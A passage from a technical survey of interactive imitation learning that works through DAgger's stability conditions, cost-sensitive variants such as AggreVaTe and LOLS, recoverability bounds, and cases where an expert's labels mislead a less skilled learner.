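Another argument for the last policy is that it has learned from the most data. In DAgger, this argument works only if the distributions of visited states stabilize, because each policy determines where the next data come from. The argument is sound in ordinary supervised learning, where all the examples come from one distribution.

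### A problem with two steps

Cheng and Boots give a very small problem in which they don't. The state is a number that starts at 0. The learner chooses an action $a_1$, which moves the state to $s_2 = \theta a_1$, where $\theta$ is a fixed positive number. It then chooses a second action $a_2$ and incurs a cost of $(s_2-a_2)^2$. The first action has no direct cost. The expert always outputs the current state, so its state stays at 0 and its cost is 0.

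The learner must output the same number $x$ at both steps, whatever the state. Its cost is $(\theta x - x)^2 = (\theta-1)^2x^2$, so it can do the task perfectly by choosing $x=0$, even though it cannot copy the expert's rule.

In round $n$ the learner outputs $x_n$ and reaches the state $\theta x_n$, which the expert labels $\theta x_n$. The new policy minimises the total squared error over all the labels so far, so it is their average:

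$$x_{n+1} = \theta\,\frac{x_1+\dots+x_n}{n} = \left(1-\frac{1-\theta}{n}\right)x_n .$$

Suppose $\theta=10$ and $x_1=1$. The learner reaches 10 and receives the label 10, so $x_2=10$. It then reaches 100, and averaging the labels 10 and 100 gives $x_3=55$. Next it reaches 550, and averaging the three labels gives $x_4=220$. With $\theta=0.5$, each label is smaller than the action that led to it, and $x$ shrinks.

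| Round | $x_n$ for $\theta=0.5$ | Task cost | $x_n$ for $\theta=10$ | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 10 | 8,100 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.035 | 55 | 245,025 |
| 4 | 0.313 | 0.024 | 220 | 3,920,400 |
| 5 | 0.273 | 0.019 | 715 | 41,409,225 |

The starting value of 1 represents limited numerical precision. A policy fitted to the expert's own run would otherwise start at exactly 0 and stay there. With $\theta=10$, even a starting error of one millionth brings $x$ to about 6.9 by round 20.

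The policy gets worse because each round treats the labels as fixed targets, even though a target moves when the learner moves towards it. Here the target moves ten times as far as the learner does. Unlike DAgger, gradient descent on the task cost would account for the policy's effect on the states, so it would go to 0.

Keeping the old data only slows the divergence. A learner fitted only to the latest label would go through 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The old data also slow convergence when $\theta=0.5$. A learner fitted only to the latest label would then halve its error every round, while the aggregating learner's error is still 0.057 in round 100.

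As with lock-in, the failure depends on a restricted policy class. If the learner could output a multiple of the state, it could identify the expert's rule from one labelled visit to any nonzero state.

Real policies have bounded parameters, so suppose $x$ must lie between −100 and 100. With $\theta=10$ the sequence is then 1, 10, 55, 100, and it stays at 100. The final policy has a cost of 810,000, the highest in the class and 10,000 times the cost of the first policy, which is the best in the sequence. The sequence converges in this version, so convergence alone is not evidence that the final policy is good.

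### The stability condition

The general result concerns how quickly the target moves. Let $F(y,x)$ be the average loss of policy $x$ on the states that policy $y$ visits, where $x$ and $y$ are now the policies' parameters. Let $\alpha$ be a lower bound on how sharply $F$ curves as $x$ changes, and let $\beta$ be an upper bound on how fast the slope of $F$ in $x$ changes as $y$ changes. The constant $\beta$ is therefore large when small changes of policy lead to very different states. The stability constant is $\theta=\beta/\alpha$, which in the two-step problem is the same $\theta$ as before.

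Cheng and Boots prove that the last policy satisfies

$$F(x_N,x_N) \le \tilde\varepsilon + \frac{(\theta e^{1-\theta}G)^2}{2\alpha}\,N^{2(\theta-1)} ,$$

where $G$ limits how steep the loss can be. If $\theta<1$, the second term vanishes and the sequence of policies converges. The term $\tilde\varepsilon$ is a bound on the best achievable loss on the states of any *one* policy in the class. This is a weaker requirement than a small $\varepsilon_N$, for which one policy has to fit the pooled states of many. In the two-step problem without limits on $x$, $\tilde\varepsilon$ is 0, because for any single state some $x$ matches the expert's label exactly.

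The two-step problem shows that the rate in the bound cannot be improved in general. The second term shrinks slowly when $\theta$ is just below the threshold. Making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many rounds at $\theta=0.5$, but 100,000 times as many at $\theta=0.9$. Just above the threshold, a decline may be hard to notice. With $\theta=1.1$ and a start at 1, the two-step learner has only reached about 1.67 by round 100.

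When the value is above 1, the bound no longer guarantees anything about the last policy. Training may still succeed on a given problem, because the constants describe the worst case over the whole policy class, and training may never go near the region where the states are so sensitive.

Finite samples also reduce the advantage of keeping the last policy. If every round has the same number of samples $m$, the bound for the last policy contains a constant error of order $1/m$, comparable to the error from selecting the best policy. Collecting more samples in later rounds removes this constant error.

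These results are for value aggregation, a broader framework that Ross and Bagnell proposed in 2014 under the name AggreVaTe. It trains the learner on how much each action would raise the expert's cost-to-go, whereas DAgger trains it on disagreement with the expert. DAgger is the special case in which the cost of an action is its distance from the expert's action. The last-policy bound therefore also bounds DAgger's imitation loss, if the loss has the required curvature. Bounding task cost still requires recoverability.

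The counterexample also works for ordinary DAgger, but with a different threshold. The first action doesn't affect the expert's cost-to-go, so it has no influence in value aggregation. Ordinary DAgger, however, also trains on the expert's label at the starting state, which is 0. Each run then contributes the labels 0 and $\theta x_n$, which halves the average. The learner diverges when $\theta$ exceeds 2, and with $\theta=10$ its successive values are 1, 5, 15, 35 and 70.

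### Adding demonstrations, or letting the expert drive

Increasing $\alpha$ or reducing $\beta$ lowers the ratio $\theta$, which can make training stable. Regularisation increases $\alpha$ by adding a penalty $\lambda R(x)$ to the loss, where $R$ has at least as much curvature as the loss. Cheng and Boots show that $\lambda>\theta-1$ is enough for convergence.

One suitable penalty is the learner's disagreement with the expert on the expert's own states, which amounts to adding ordinary demonstrations to the dataset. In the two-step problem every demonstration has the label 0. With $\theta=10$ and $\lambda=19$, each new policy is half the average of the earlier ones, so the policies are 1, 0.5 and 0.375, just as they were with $\theta=0.5$. But $\lambda=19$ gives the demonstrations 19 times the weight of the learner's own runs. This is close to behaviour cloning, which is the right choice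 in this problem, but a less extreme $\theta$ would allow the interactive data more weight.

Regularisation loosens the bound by a factor of up to $1+\lambda$. This matters little when the policy class can fit the expert well on the states of any one policy, because $\tilde\varepsilon$ is then small.

Mixing the expert's actions with the learner's reduces $\beta$ instead, because the learner has less influence on the states. If the expert acts with probability $q$ at each step, the stability constant is multiplied by at most $1-q^T$, so $q>(1-1/\theta)^{1/T}$ guarantees convergence. For the two-step problem with $\theta=10$, this threshold is 0.95, though a direct calculation shows that any $q$ above 0.9 is enough. For 100 steps with $\theta=2$, the formula requires the expert to make 99.3% of the decisions.

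The guarantee for mixing also includes a penalty of $2M\min(1,Tq)$, where $M$ is an upper limit on the loss. At values of $q$ like these, the penalty is $2M$, which is more than the largest possible loss, so the bound doesn't show that the final policy is good. The guarantee also assumes a constant $q$, whereas DAgger usually reduces $q$ to zero over time. In an unstable problem, reducing $q$ only delays the growth of any remaining error. Adding demonstrations seems the better remedy for both reasons.

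### Judging each policy on its own states

The no-regret property in DAgger's proof concerns static regret, which compares the whole sequence with one fixed policy. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, argue for a stricter measure called dynamic regret. With $\ell_n$ for the loss on the states that policy $x_n$ visits, it is

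$$R_D = \sum_{n=1}^N \ell_n(x_n) - \sum_{n=1}^N \min_x \ell_n(x) .$$

The minimum is inside the sum, so the comparison policy can differ in every round. A car could have low static regret because it follows lanes well on most of the pooled data, even if it handles near-collisions badly. To have low dynamic regret, it has to do nearly as well as its policy class allows on the situations it currently meets.

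Dynamic regret is never smaller than static regret, and no algorithm can keep it low if the losses change arbitrarily. In imitation learning, the losses change only because the policy does. Lee and colleagues show that if the same ratio $\beta/\alpha$ is below 1, the best policy for the current states moves less from one round to the next than the learner does, so the learner can catch up. In that case, exactly one policy is optimal on the states it visits, DAgger's average dynamic regret goes to zero at a rate of $\max(N^{-1},N^{2\theta-2})$, and where training starts makes no difference in the long run. This rate follows directly from the bound of Cheng and Boots. The new results from Lee and colleagues include similar guarantees, under somewhat stricter conditions, for methods that take gradient steps instead of refitting to all the data.

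Low dynamic regret still doesn't show that a policy is good. In the tree, "always right" has zero dynamic regret. So does $x=100$ in the bounded two-step problem, where the learner reaches 1,000 and 100 is the closest it can get to that label. The theory's assumptions exclude both cases. But even when only one policy is optimal on its own states, another policy might have a lower loss because it leads to easier states.

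The assumptions also exclude systems in which a small change in policy can cause a sudden change in the states, such as a car that steers slightly differently at a fork and ends up on another road. Later work by Cheng, Lee, Goldberg and Boots, which Lee and colleagues discuss in a revised version of their paper, extends the analysis to other online problems but still requires the losses to change smoothly.

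In one experiment, a linear learner trained for 100 rounds to balance a pole on a cart by pushing left or right. When each push was weak, DAgger's policies approached the expert's performance. When the pushes were five times as strong, performance swung up and down from round to round, which the researchers call chattering, so the quality of the last policy depended on when training stopped. A simulated two-legged walker with control forces five times the normal strength behaved the same way over 300 rounds.

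The researchers chose these settings because training did not converge in them, so the results do not show how common chattering is. They then tested a method that estimates the stability constant during training and increases the regularisation accordingly. It reduced chattering in most cart-pole trials and stabilised training on the walker. It also made training steadier on a one-legged hopper, but the hopper travelled less far on average. A strong penalty can make the policies converge by pulling them towards whichever policy minimises the penalty, and that policy may not hop well. This is another reason to use demonstrations as the penalty where they are available.

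### An expert that is still learning

So far the labels have changed only because the learner changed, but the expert can change too. A person controlling an unfamiliar robot improves with practice, and a planning program may be learning how the system behaves while it gives labels. DAgger keeps the early labels even if the expert would no longer agree with them.

Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, show that this need not prevent learning. Let $\psi_i$ be the expert in round $i$ and $\psi_N$ the expert in the last round. They measure regret against the labels that $\psi_N$ would have given throughout, and prove that

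$$R(\psi_N) \le R(\psi_1,\dots,\psi_N) + 4\delta\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{E}\,\|\psi_N(s)-\psi_i(s)\| ,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest possible distance between two actions and the expectation is over the states the learner visits in round $i$. The first term on the right is the ordinary regret against the labels the learner actually received. The second is the price of the expert's changes of mind.

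For example, let steering run from −1 to 1, so that $\delta=2$, and suppose the labels in round $i$ are within $1/i$ of the final ones. The second term averages at most 0.41 per round over 100 rounds, and at most 0.008 over 10,000. If the expert's labels converge, this average goes to zero, so any method whose average regret vanishes against the changing labels also has vanishing average regret against the final ones. The result holds for static and dynamic regret, but the dynamic version again needs a condition on how strongly the policy affects the states.

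These guarantees require the expert to converge but not to improve. An expert who settles into a bad habit meets that requirement, and the learner will copy the habit. Balakrishna and colleagues acknowledge that good task performance depends on the labels improving.

In their experiments the expert was PETS, a planning program that learned a model of the system from the learner's runs. After each run, DAgger refitted the learner to PETS's labels. On simulated reaching and pushing tasks, the learner performed nearly as well as PETS itself and ran much faster, taking 0.29 seconds on the reaching task compared with 24.77 for PETS. The method also worked on a physical surgical robot, although the learner took longer to catch up with the expert when it had to control two arms.

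The expert here is a planner that can improve its model only with data from places the learner visits. If the learner avoids part of the task, the planner's labels for that part may stay poor. The researchers suggest adding noise to the learner's actions to give the planner more varied experience, but they did not need to for these tasks.

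## Rare disastrous mistakes and frequent harmless ones

Even when DAgger trains without lock-in or instability and finds the policy with the lowest imitation loss, that policy can do badly at the task. The usual loss counts disagreements with the expert and weights them equally, however harmful each one is. A learner that cannot avoid every error may therefore end up with a policy that makes one disastrous mistake instead of one that makes several harmless ones.

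Suppose an expert drives a cliff road for 100 steps at a task cost of 0. Policy A disagrees with the expert once, at a bend on the first step, and drives off the cliff, which incurs a task cost of 1 at every step. At the bottom, A goes straight, as the expert would, so it never disagrees again. Policy B takes the bend correctly but disagrees with the expert ten times on easy stretches, at a task cost of 0.1 each time.

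| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in 100 steps | 1 | 10 |
| Imitation loss | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Task cost | 100 | 1 |

Suppose the policy class contains only A and B, and their error rates are the same on whatever states DAgger collects. DAgger then chooses A, so $\varepsilon_N$ is 0.01. The recoverability $u$ is 100, because a wrong action at the bend costs that much even if the expert takes over afterwards. The main term of DAgger's bound is

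$$u\,T\,\varepsilon_N = 100\cdot 100\cdot 0.01 = 100 .$$

The bound holds but is uninformative, since no policy can have a cost above 100 in this run. For B, the same product is 1,000, which is a thousand times its actual cost.

The conflict arises only when no policy in the class avoids both kinds of error. If a policy could drive both the bend and the easy stretches as the expert does, it would have zero loss and zero task cost, and DAgger would select it over A and B. The steering rule might be so limited, for example, that any response to the image sharp enough to take the bend also makes the car wobble on the straights.

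Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give a similar example of a problem with DAgger's loss. A learner is driving near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert only goes straight, which is very easy to imitate, so driving off at once can be a good way to agree with the expert. They add that even a crude estimate of how bad a fall would be may improve the learned policy.

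In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) prove that a policy that disagrees with the expert less often can earn far less reward. Their problem has $T$ steps and a maximum reward of $T$, and the policy class contains only "always left" and "always right". "Always left" disagrees with the expert on a fraction of steps of order $1/T$ and earns nothing. "Always right" disagrees much more often but earns $T-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $T=300$ and $\alpha=0.5$, "always right" earns 299.5 out of a possible 300. They measure each policy's loss on the states it visits, which is the loss DAgger is meant to minimise, so better data collection would not change which policy has the lower loss.

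### Training on what mistakes cost

Ross and Bagnell's remedy, AggreVaTe, trains on the expert's cost-to-go instead of on disagreement with the expert. To collect one data point, the current policy drives up to a random time $t$. The car then takes an exploratory action, and the expert drives the rest of the run. The cost from that point on is an estimate of the expert's cost-to-go after the action. AggreVaTe adds this estimate, along with the state, time and action, to the data from earlier rounds and trains a new policy to choose actions with a low cost-to-go. A simple way is to fit a function that predicts the cost-to-go of each action, then take the action with the lowest prediction.

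This is a better target because of an identity that also appears in DAgger's proof. Let $Q^*_t(s,a)$ be the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$ and leaving the rest to the expert, and let $d^t_\pi$ be the distribution of states that policy $\pi$ reaches at time $t$. Then

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^t_\pi}\big[Q^*_t(s,\pi(s))-Q^*_t(s,\pi^*(s))\big].$$

The extra cost-to-go of a policy's actions, summed over the states it visits, exactly equals its extra task cost. In the illustration, the extra cost-to-go averages 1 per step for A and 0.01 for B, so the ranking is now correct. The states at the bottom of the cliff also no longer matter, because every action there has the same cost-to-go.

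AggreVaTe's guarantee concerns a policy $\bar\pi$ that picks one of the $N$ trained policies at random at the start of each run. With unlimited data in each round and a no-regret learner,

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}J(\bar\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T\,\varepsilon_{\text{class}} ,$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the smallest average extra cost that any one policy in the class achieves on the pooled states, compared with the cheapest action in each state. In the illustration it is at most 0.01, so the second term is at most 1, which is what B really costs. There is no factor of $u$, since the cost of each mistake is already in $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (2022) puts DAgger and AggreVaTe in one framework, in which DAgger's label amounts to charging $u$ for every action except the expert's. DAgger's guarantee in effect prices every mistake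 as if it were the worst one possible.

AggreVaTe still measures its loss on the pooled states, so it can lock in on the tree as DAgger does. The expert's cost-to-go can also mislead a learner that cannot drive as well as the expert.

AggreVaTe also gathers information more slowly than DAgger. A run of 100 steps gives DAgger 100 labels but gives AggreVaTe one cost estimate, for one action in one state. If there are three possible actions and AggreVaTe chooses both the time and the action at random, on average only one run in 300 tests driving straight on at the bend. In that run the car goes off the cliff, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. Ross and Bagnell acknowledge that DAgger is more practical in many settings for this reason, and suggest training with DAgger first, then refining the result with AggreVaTe.

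Limited data also weaken the guarantee. With random exploration and a fitted cost predictor, the main term is $2\sqrt{|A|}\,T$ times the square root of the predictor's error, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $T$ is the number of steps, and the error is the predictor's average squared error minus that of the best possible predictor. With three actions and 100 steps, the guarantee allows an extra task cost of about 3.5 even when the error is only 0.0001.

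### When the expert can supply the costs

Some experts are programs that already estimate the value of every action, so no extra runs are needed. Bastani and colleagues used such an expert, a neural network, to train decision trees, which are easier to check for safety properties. Their method, Q-DAgger, weights the loss in each state by the difference in value between the best and worst actions. The resulting bound has no separate factor of $u$, so it stays small if the learner is accurate in what they call critical states, where one wrong action loses all later reward. A version called VIPER resamples the data in proportion to these weights and fits a tree to the resampled data.

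VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. With fewer than 1,000 nodes, they performed perfectly on Pong (given the positions of objects instead of pixels), a simpler version of Pong, and a pole-balancing task. The formal guarantee doesn't cover trees, because their loss isn't convex. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

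Weighting each state by the cost of its worst action helps when some states are dangerous and others are not, but it can fail when both harmless and disastrous mistakes are possible in every state. Suppose the cliff instead runs along the whole road and a fall costs 100 in total, whichever step it happens on. Every state on the road then has a weight of 100, including those where B makes a mistake that costs 0.1. B's ten mistakes add far more to the weighted loss than A's single one, so A has the lower loss again. In such cases the learner needs the cost of the action it chose.

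### Which policy should start and finish each run

AggreVaTe uses the learner to reach a state and the expert to finish the run. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) gives small counterexamples to several other combinations of the two. The paper studies structured prediction, in which a program makes a series of linked decisions, such as choosing the grammatical role of each word in a sentence, and incurs a loss at the end. It calls the expert a reference policy because the expert may perform poorly.

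In the first example, the expert both starts and finishes the runs. The learner chooses between $a$ and $b$, then makes a second choice. The expert takes $a$, but it would make the right second choice after either action, so both appear to add no loss and the learner may take $b$. Because the expert never takes $b$, the data contain no example of the choice that follows it. The learner has to guess and chooses the bad action half the time, even though its loss on the training examples is zero.

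In the second example, the learner finishes the runs. $a$ and $b$ then look identical to the learner, so it picks between them at random. If it acts badly after $b$, retraining never corrects this, because no training example starts from the state $b$ leads to. Both examples are fixed by collecting the training states from the learner's own runs, as DAgger does, and knowing the costs of actions does not remove the need for this.

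In the third example the learner starts the runs and a suboptimal expert finishes them, as in AggreVaTe. The two possible second states look the same to the learner, so it must make the same second choice in both. The following losses illustrate the structure.

| First action | Expert's second choice | Other second choice |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0.9 |
| $b$ | 1.1 | 0 |

After $a$, the learner switches to the other second choice because it is better. But when the learner reconsiders the first action, the expert finishes the run, so the learner compares a loss of 1 with a loss of 1.1 and keeps $a$. It ends with a loss of 0.9, although changing only the first action would reduce the loss to 0. If the learner finished the run itself, it would compare 0.9 with 0 and switch.

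A learner that both starts and finishes every run gets no help from the expert and must discover good behaviour by trial and error, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues consider this much harder. Their algorithm, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), is a compromise in which the learner starts each run and tries each available action at a state it reaches. After each action, the expert finishes the run with probability $\beta$, and otherwise the learner does. With $\beta=1/2$ in the last example, the average losses are 0.95 for $a$ and 0.55 for $b$, so the learner switches to $b$.

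The guarantee for LOLS bounds a weighted sum of two quantities: the learner's extra loss compared with the expert, with weight $\beta$, and what the learner could gain by changing single decisions, with weight $1-\beta$. If the expert is optimal, neither can be negative, so a small sum means the learner is close to the expert and has little to gain from such changes. If the expert is poor, the first quantity can be very negative and cancel out a large second one. Suppose $\beta$ is 1/2, the expert's loss is 10 and the learner's is 4. The first quantity is then $-6$, so the weighted sum can be zero even when the gains from single changes, added up over the decisions, are 6. The learner does much better than the expert here but may still be far from the best it could do.

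Mixing the two ways of finishing also has a drawback when the expert is good. Suppose action $a$ has cost 0 if the expert finishes and 1 if the learner does, while action $b$ has cost 1 if the expert finishes and 0 if the learner does. Each action has an average cost of 0.5, but the benchmark in the guarantee has a cost of 0 because it takes the best action separately for each way of finishing. This gap remains even if the policy class is unrestricted.

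Reaching a policy that no single change can improve may also take an extremely long time. Chang and colleagues represent a policy as a string of $T$ zeros and ones, one per decision, and consider any method that changes one decision at a time. With three decisions, they choose losses that force the method through 000, 001, 011, 111 and 110. The number of updates can grow like $2^T$, even when the exact loss of every neighbouring policy is available. They designed this example to be as bad as possible, and it doesn't apply to a loss that only counts wrong decisions.

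They also tested the combinations on dependency parsing, the task of finding which word each word in a sentence depends on (its parent). The percentages below are the share of words linked to the correct parent.

| Quality of expert | Who chooses the states | Expert finishes | Mixture finishes | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Expert | 87.2 | 89.7 | 88.2 |
| Optimal | Learner | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
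| Suboptimal | Expert | 83.3 | 87.2 | 81.6 |
| Suboptimal | Learner | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | Expert | 68.7 | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Bad | Learner | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The bad expert chose arbitrary legal actions, and LOLS still came within about a point of its result with an optimal expert. The suboptimal expert was a greedy rule that had been the default in this field until shortly before, so poor experts are a practical concern too. The mixture had no clear advantage on two other tasks. It lowered accuracy from 95.61% to 94.13% in labelling parts of speech with an optimal expert. In classifying network intrusions with a bad expert, as long as the learner chose the states, the average cost was 0.266 whichever policy finished the run.

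These gains depend on having a correct answer to compare each finished run with. The parser had hand-annotated sentences, so it could learn from the losses even when the expert's actions were uninformative. A robot would need a measure of how badly it performed the task, and people often turn to imitation because they don't have one.

*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) also objects, on theoretical grounds, to mixing the two kinds of cost estimate in LOLS. Its version for language models trains on the expert's estimates for a set number of rounds and then switches to reinforcement learning. This is close to the order Ross and Bagnell suggested, with the expert's help first and the more demanding refinement later.

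### Learning from a poor expert

DAgger's bound guarantees little when the expert is poor. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLIF* that people are often better at noticing a mistake than at correcting it. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. DAgger would teach the car to brake hard at that point, although it should have avoided the situation earlier.

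RLIF uses the timing of the expert's interventions as its training signal. The action just before the expert steps in gets a reward of −1, every other action gets 0, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to need few interventions. The expert's corrections go into the data, but the learner doesn't have to copy them. Across simulated control tasks, Luo and colleagues report that RLIF did two to three times better on average than the best DAgger variants, with a larger gap when the expert was worse. They also trained a real robot with a person supervising.

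The method needs interventions to be more likely after bad actions. In the main simulated setting, the expert intervened with a fixed high probability whenever the learner's action was worse than the expert's by a set amount. The simulation compared the two actions using a separate value function, which could be much better than the expert's own policy. This is a reasonable model of someone who can recognise good driving but can't drive well. It also means the timing of the interventions carried information that the corrective actions did not, which explains part of the advantage over DAgger.

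RLIF can fail to account for the cost of mistakes, just as DAgger does. If the expert intervened after every disagreement in the cliff illustration, A would receive one penalty and B ten. If the expert intervened only for mistakes with a cost above 0.1, A would still receive one penalty but B would receive none. Because RLIF gives every intervention the same penalty, the threshold for intervening has to reflect the cost of the mistake.

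Another approach is to improve the expert during training. *Dual Policy Iteration* (Sun, Gordon and colleagues, 2018) analyses methods that alternate between a slow planner and a fast learner. The planner searches for a better policy near the learner's current one, and the learner then imitates the planner using the planner's cost-to-go. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero works similarly. If the planner finds real improvements and each update is small enough, the learner's task cost falls each round. These methods don't depend on a good initial expert, but the planner needs the task cost and an accurate model, given or learned, of how the system responds.

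### Recoverability decides how much interaction saves

Several results since 2011 show that the value of interaction depends heavily on how much harm a single mistake can do. Spencer and colleagues compare three small problems in which one state has no penalty and every other state has a penalty of 1 per step. The policy class cannot match the expert, and $\varepsilon$ is the error that remains. When the expert can return to the penalty-free state in one step, behaviour cloning can have an error of order $T^2\varepsilon$. When the return takes $k$ steps, DAgger's error is of order $kT\varepsilon$, while cloning and the reweighting method ALICE can reach $T^2\varepsilon$. When return is impossible, every method can have an error of order $T^2\varepsilon$. With 100 steps and $\varepsilon=0.001$, DAgger's error is on the order of 0.5 when recovery takes five steps and can be on the order of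 10 when recovery is impossible.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about the amount of data. If the number of states is finite and nothing limits the harm from a mistake, querying the expert interactively cannot improve on cloning in the worst case. *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the harm has a limit $u$, cloning needs data in proportion to $T^2$ and DAgger in proportion to $uT$. For $T=100$, DAgger therefore needs 50 times less data if $u=2$, but the same amount if $u=100$. The paper notes that $u$ is often not small in tasks with serious risks.

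For continuous actions, such as steering angles, almost every action differs slightly from the expert's, so a fixed penalty per disagreement makes little sense. Li and Zhang use a version of recoverability that limits the increase in cost-to-go in proportion to the distance between the two actions. A small steering error then does little harm unless the cost-to-go changes abruptly, as it does at the edge of a cliff.

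How one counts the expert's work also matters. Foster and colleagues count whole labelled runs when they show that interaction has no general advantage, even with $u=1$. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* counts single labels instead. Its algorithm, STAGGER, picks one random state from each of the learner's runs, asks the expert to label only that state, and updates the policy. With $n$ labels, the gap between the learner's and the expert's task performance is of order $uT/n$, ignoring the size of the policy class.

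Suppose one of these interactive labels costs $C$ times as much as a label from an ordinary demonstration. For the same budget, the bound for cloning is of order $RT/(Cn)$, where $R$ is the largest possible difference in total reward between runs. STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/u$. If $R$ is 100 and $u$ is 2, an interactive label is worth up to about 50 times the price of an ordinary one. If one mistake can reduce the total reward by $R$, then $R/u$ is 1 and the bounds no longer guarantee a saving.

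In 1,000-step simulations of four robots, STAGGER often needed half as many labels to match or beat cloning, though its advantage was smaller on the easier tasks. The theory behind STAGGER assumes that the policy class contains the expert. It covers how quickly the learner can reach a policy without costly errors, but not which errors to accept when some are unavoidable.

Liu and colleagues' own method, AdapMen, addresses that choice by deciding when the expert takes over during training. The expert steps in only if the learner's action would raise the expert's cost-to-go by more than a threshold $p$, and the dataset keeps only those corrections. If the learner fits them with error $\varepsilon$, its extra task cost is at most

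$$pT+\delta\,\varepsilon\,T^2 ,$$

where $\delta$ is the fraction of steps at which the expert steps in. The first term is the price of ignoring small mistakes, and the second becomes small if serious ones are rare. With $T=100$, $\varepsilon=0.01$, $p=0.02$ and $\delta=0.05$, the total is 7, compared with 100 for cloning. On the cliff road, a threshold of 0.2 would make the expert step in only at the bend. B fits that correction perfectly and A does not, so the learner would choose B. But the expert has to know what each action would cost, so this method, like AggreVaTe, needs information that DAgger does without.

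All these results depend on how well the expert could recover. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) instead decides where to collect data based on the learner's own ability to recover. Its method, RECON, simulates the current policy for several steps in a learned model of the environment and estimates whether the policy would get back to states like the expert's. It then collects more experience near the expert's usual states, where recovery looks possible, and less in places that are merely unfamiliar. These estimates correlated strongly with recovery in real runs. In the cliff illustration, this would reduce the data collected from the 99 states after the fall, but the learner would still need the information that the mistake at the bend does a thousand times as much harm as one on the straight.

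## An expert whose skill the learner lacks

The best action at each step depends on how well the agent will carry out the rest of the plan. An expert's label can therefore be wrong for a less skilled learner, even when it is right for the expert.

Suppose a path forks into a narrow ledge, 20 steps long, and a slower road. The expert never falls from the ledge, so it labels the fork "take the ledge". The learner has a 0.05 chance of falling at each step, so it gets across with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The road is safe for both. If the cost is 100 for a fall, 10 for the delay on the road and 0 for a successful crossing, the learner's expected cost is about 64 by the ledge and 10 by the road.

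DAgger trains the learner to take the ledge. Every run adds another "ledge" label at the fork and none for the road, so further rounds only strengthen the choice. If the learner puts its foot where the expert would but the foot slides, it matches every label and has an imitation loss of zero, yet it falls in nearly two runs out of three. The policy is bad even though the labels are correct about what the expert would do.

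DAgger's guarantee holds here too. It compares the learner's cost with $J(\pi^*)$, the cost of following the expert's rule in the environment where the learner acts, not with the cost of the expert's own crossings. Following that rule with the learner's feet also costs 64.

Copying is safe in a state $s$ when the expert and the learner would have the same best action there:

$$\arg\min_a Q^{*}(s,a) = \arg\min_a Q^{\hat\pi}(s,a) .$$

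$Q^{*}$ is the cost-to-go after action $a$ if the expert takes over, and $Q^{\hat\pi}$ is the cost-to-go if the learner continues. At the fork, the same action minimizes both only if the learner slips on fewer than about one step in 190. At its actual slip rate, the learner should take a ledge that is two steps long but not one that is three steps long.

### Who finishes the run

AggreVaTe, which trains on the expert's cost-to-go, makes the same choice at the fork. The expert finishes each run and gets across, so the ledge's cost-to-go appears lower by 10.

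| First move | Cost if the expert finishes | Cost if the learner finishes | Average if each finishes half the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 0 | 64 | 32 |
| Road | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last column shows the mixture used by LOLS, Chang and colleagues' algorithm. It favours the road when the learner finishes more than about 16% of the runs, but the falls happen in those runs.

The expert's cost-to-go is consistent with the identity from the previous section, in which the extra cost-to-go of a policy's actions adds up to its extra task cost. Suppose the slips are wrong choices of footing that the expert would avoid but no policy in the class can. The identity then gives the right totals, 64 for the ledge and 10 for the road, but it assigns the whole 64 to the steps along the ledge and none to the decision at the fork.

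Training cannot reduce the errors on the ledge, and its scoring gives no credit for avoiding them. On data pooled from ledge runs, a policy that would take the road gets a penalty of 10 at the fork, plus the same 64 for footing errors as a policy that takes the ledge, because the algorithm scores it on ledge states it would never reach. Its total is 74 against 64 for the ledge policy, so AggreVaTe keeps the ledge. Plain imitation loss is also lower for the ledge, even when each policy is scored on its own states, because a ledge run contains 0.64 disagreements with the expert on average and a road run contains one.

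The choice between labels and costs can depend on computing time. *Leveraging Experience in Lazy Search* (2021), a paper on path planning, first defines a target using the expert's action values, which requires running the expert to the end each time. Because this was slow, the researchers trained on the expert's chosen actions instead. At the fork, the change would make no difference, because both targets assume that the expert finishes. The paper also suggests using the policy's own results to improve it after imitation, since some policies in the class may outperform the approximate expert. The learner could discover the road in that second stage if it tried the road often enough to compare the results.

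### The block-stacking robot

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a related example in *Against mimicry*, a blog post on the website Arbital. A person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks. It can also knock the pile over in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

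Christiano points out that, by many natural definitions of imitation, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The person wants the robot to stack slowly but never stacks that way themselves, so slow stacking doesn't count as imitation. He gives three such definitions: the probability that the robot and the person do the same thing, the KL divergence between their behaviour, and the difficulty of telling them apart.

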